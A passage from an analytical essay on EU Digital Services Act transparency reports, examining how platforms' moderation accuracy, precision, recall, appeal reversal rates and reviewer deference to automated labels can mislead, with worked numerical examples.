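The first reports show how much these choices matter. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, but the platforms can't all have measured it on similar cases. If a platform calculated its three figures from a single set of cases, they reveal the share of violations in that set:

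share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The fraction is the share of cases the system got wrong, divided by the number of errors (misses and false alarms) per violation in the set.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
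| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The last column is approximate because the published figures are rounded. (Facebook's row assumes that its 100% stands for anything above 99.5%.)

On these numbers, a system that removed nothing would also get YouTube's accuracy of 98.92%. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative in the same period, so the recall of 0.15% doesn't show that it leaves nearly every violation up. It probably counted very few of those actions as the work of the system being scored. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

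TikTok's accuracy is 91.8%, but 96% of the cases in the set are violations, so removing everything would be right more often. Facebook's perfect score and TikTok's lower one therefore don't show which platform makes fewer mistakes.

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of cases. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy must be at least about 89%, even after allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reports a lower figure. It may have used different samples for each figure or averaged them in different ways.

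TikTok's recall probably isn't recall in the usual sense either. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as reporting that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. The same numbers appear in TikTok's EU report as recall and precision. If "all violating content" means content that TikTok eventually acted on, its recall is the automated share of enforcement and leaves out violations that nobody found.

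Such a figure can improve when human review gets worse. Suppose the model removes 938 violations and people find another 62, which gives a "recall" of 93.8%. If the platform cuts staff and people find only 40, the figure rises to 95.9%, although the platform catches fewer violations. TikTok has cut its staff. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and reports that 94.1% of removals were automated in the first half of 2026. These numbers don't show whether human reviewers found fewer violations as a result.

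Comparing a platform's figures over time can be just as misleading. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The drop to 91.8% in the second half more likely reflects a change of definition than a tenfold increase in the error rate, from 0.8% to 8.2%.

### Counts and languages

Even the volumes of moderation decisions that platforms report are doubtful, although the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* claims that they are now easy to compare across platforms. Platforms must also send a record of each restriction to a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared those records with the platforms' reports. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, while the database contained about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported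 extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated.

A change in counting method can also look like a change in behaviour. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat's count of notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 after Snapchat changed its reporting method. The study also notes that Meta later revised its number of Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 from 6 to 25. Anyone comparing reports should therefore record which version they used.

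The figures by language are incomplete. Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported accuracy by country instead, which can hide low accuracy in one language if a country has several. Pinterest provided neither breakdown.

A figure for a small language also needs someone to supply the reference labels. The Danish centre counted 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators across Facebook and Instagram, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. If that one person decides a case in Maltese, a blind second opinion has to come from someone outside the count. Meta may have such people, but an evaluator should ask who labelled the Maltese sample before trusting the result.

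### What appeal reversals measure

Successful appeals are the most widely published evidence of mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The users who appeal are not a random sample, so the error rate across all moderation decisions may differ.

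If a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, the share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals, even if every appeal is decided correctly.

| Wrongly removed posts appealed | Correctly removed posts appealed | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 650 | 200 | 31% |
| 20% | 1% | 290 | 200 | 69% |
| 5% | 5% | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The true error rate is 10% in every row. A platform could lower its reversal rate from 31% to 10% by making appeals so tedious that most wronged users give up. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If users find those mechanisms hard to use, Meta's appeal figures will understate its mistakes.

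The choice of denominator can also change the apparent trend in errors. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Successful appeals therefore more than doubled as a share of all appeals, but may have risen only slightly as a share of all actions. Davy infers that wrongful actions increased at least somewhat, but warns that willingness to appeal varies too much between people and groups for appeals data to give an estimate of precision. Meta's precision metric avoids this problem by sampling actions whether or not anyone appealed.

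EU platforms must report how many complaints ended with the decision upheld, partly reversed, reversed or "omitted", for example because the user withdrew. If those numbers are 600, 50, 200 and 150, the reversal rate is 20% when calculated as full reversals divided by all complaints. It rises to 29% if partial reversals are included and omitted complaints are left out. Because the rate depends on these choices, a published percentage needs to come with all four numbers.

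Some errors rarely lead to an appeal. When a model wrongly clears a post, the post's owner has no reason to complain. Someone who reported the post as illegal can challenge the decision, and the template has a row for such complaints. But if nobody reported it, usually nobody appeals. Many users won't bother to appeal the removal of a joke or a comment that was only relevant that day.

Users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), one of these bodies accepts disputes about content that a platform left up as well as content it removed. Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the platform's first decision, but their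 cases are even more selected than internal appeals. The 52% therefore shows that many of the disputes were justified, but it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions.

### Appeal reviewers who see the first decision

Reviewers who know the first decision may repeat it, as some second readers did in breast screening. In the first row of the table above, 200 of 650 appeals should succeed. If the appeal reviewers uphold half of those 200 wrongful removals, only 100 appeals succeed and the reversal rate falls from 31% to 15%. The platform would seem to be making fewer mistakes, although the rate fell because its appeal reviewers missed more of them.

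The first decision is hard to hide from the reviewer of an appeal, because the appeal reveals that the platform acted. The platform can still hide the model's score and its reasons. To measure the effect of knowing the first decision, the platform could have a second reviewer decide a random sample of appeals without knowing that they are appeals. That reviewer should still see any context the user supplied, since a reversal may come from new information rather than an earlier mistake.

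Article 20(6) doesn't require any of this. It says complaints can't be decided solely by automated means, and a staff member who confirms the model's decision after looking at it for five seconds may formally satisfy that rule. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) cites research that lists several purposes for involving people in automated decisions, including correcting errors, justifying the decision and simply being present to comply with a regulation. Of these three, only correcting errors depends on the person being willing and able to disagree with the model.

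Disabling an account raises the same issue with more at stake, since the user can lose years of posts and contacts. In March 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced that the Board would review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time. In June, the Board recommended human review of difficult account appeals.

The effect of that recommendation depends on who decides which appeals are difficult. Suppose users appeal 1,000 disabled accounts, 100 of which were disabled by mistake. If the model sends human reviewers the 200 appeals on which it is least confident, and these include 60 of the mistakes, the other 40 users will never reach a person, because the model is confidently wrong about their cases. Meta could find such cases by also sending reviewers a random sample of the remaining appeals.

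### Whether any law requires a test of deference

None of the DSA duties described here requires a platform to measure how far reviewers follow a model's label. The template's categories also make deference hard to see. Platforms must count the measures they took solely by automated means and those they took without automation. A removal by a reviewer who saw the model's label doesn't clearly belong in either group, although this may be the usual kind of decision in many queues.

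Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 probably doesn't apply to an ordinary triage model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not content moderation.

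How platforms manage their reviewers may be an exception. The list includes systems that allocate work based on people's individual behaviour or monitor and evaluate their performance. A system that routes cases according to each reviewer's past error rate could fall under it. Article 14 would then protect against managers relying too heavily on the system's judgement of a reviewer, rather than against the reviewer relying on a label. Even where it applies, the article requires awareness of automation bias but does not require anyone to measure it.

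Other parts of the DSA could still make evidence of deference public. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and describe what they do to reduce them. Davy argues that platforms should use measures such as precision and recall to support claims that their moderation works, and a regulator could ask for catch rates on the same grounds. Researchers vetted by national authorities can also request internal data to study whether a platform's steps to reduce risk are adequate. Those data could reveal deference if the platform already hides some labels from reviewers at random. Otherwise, the researchers would need the platform to run a new test.
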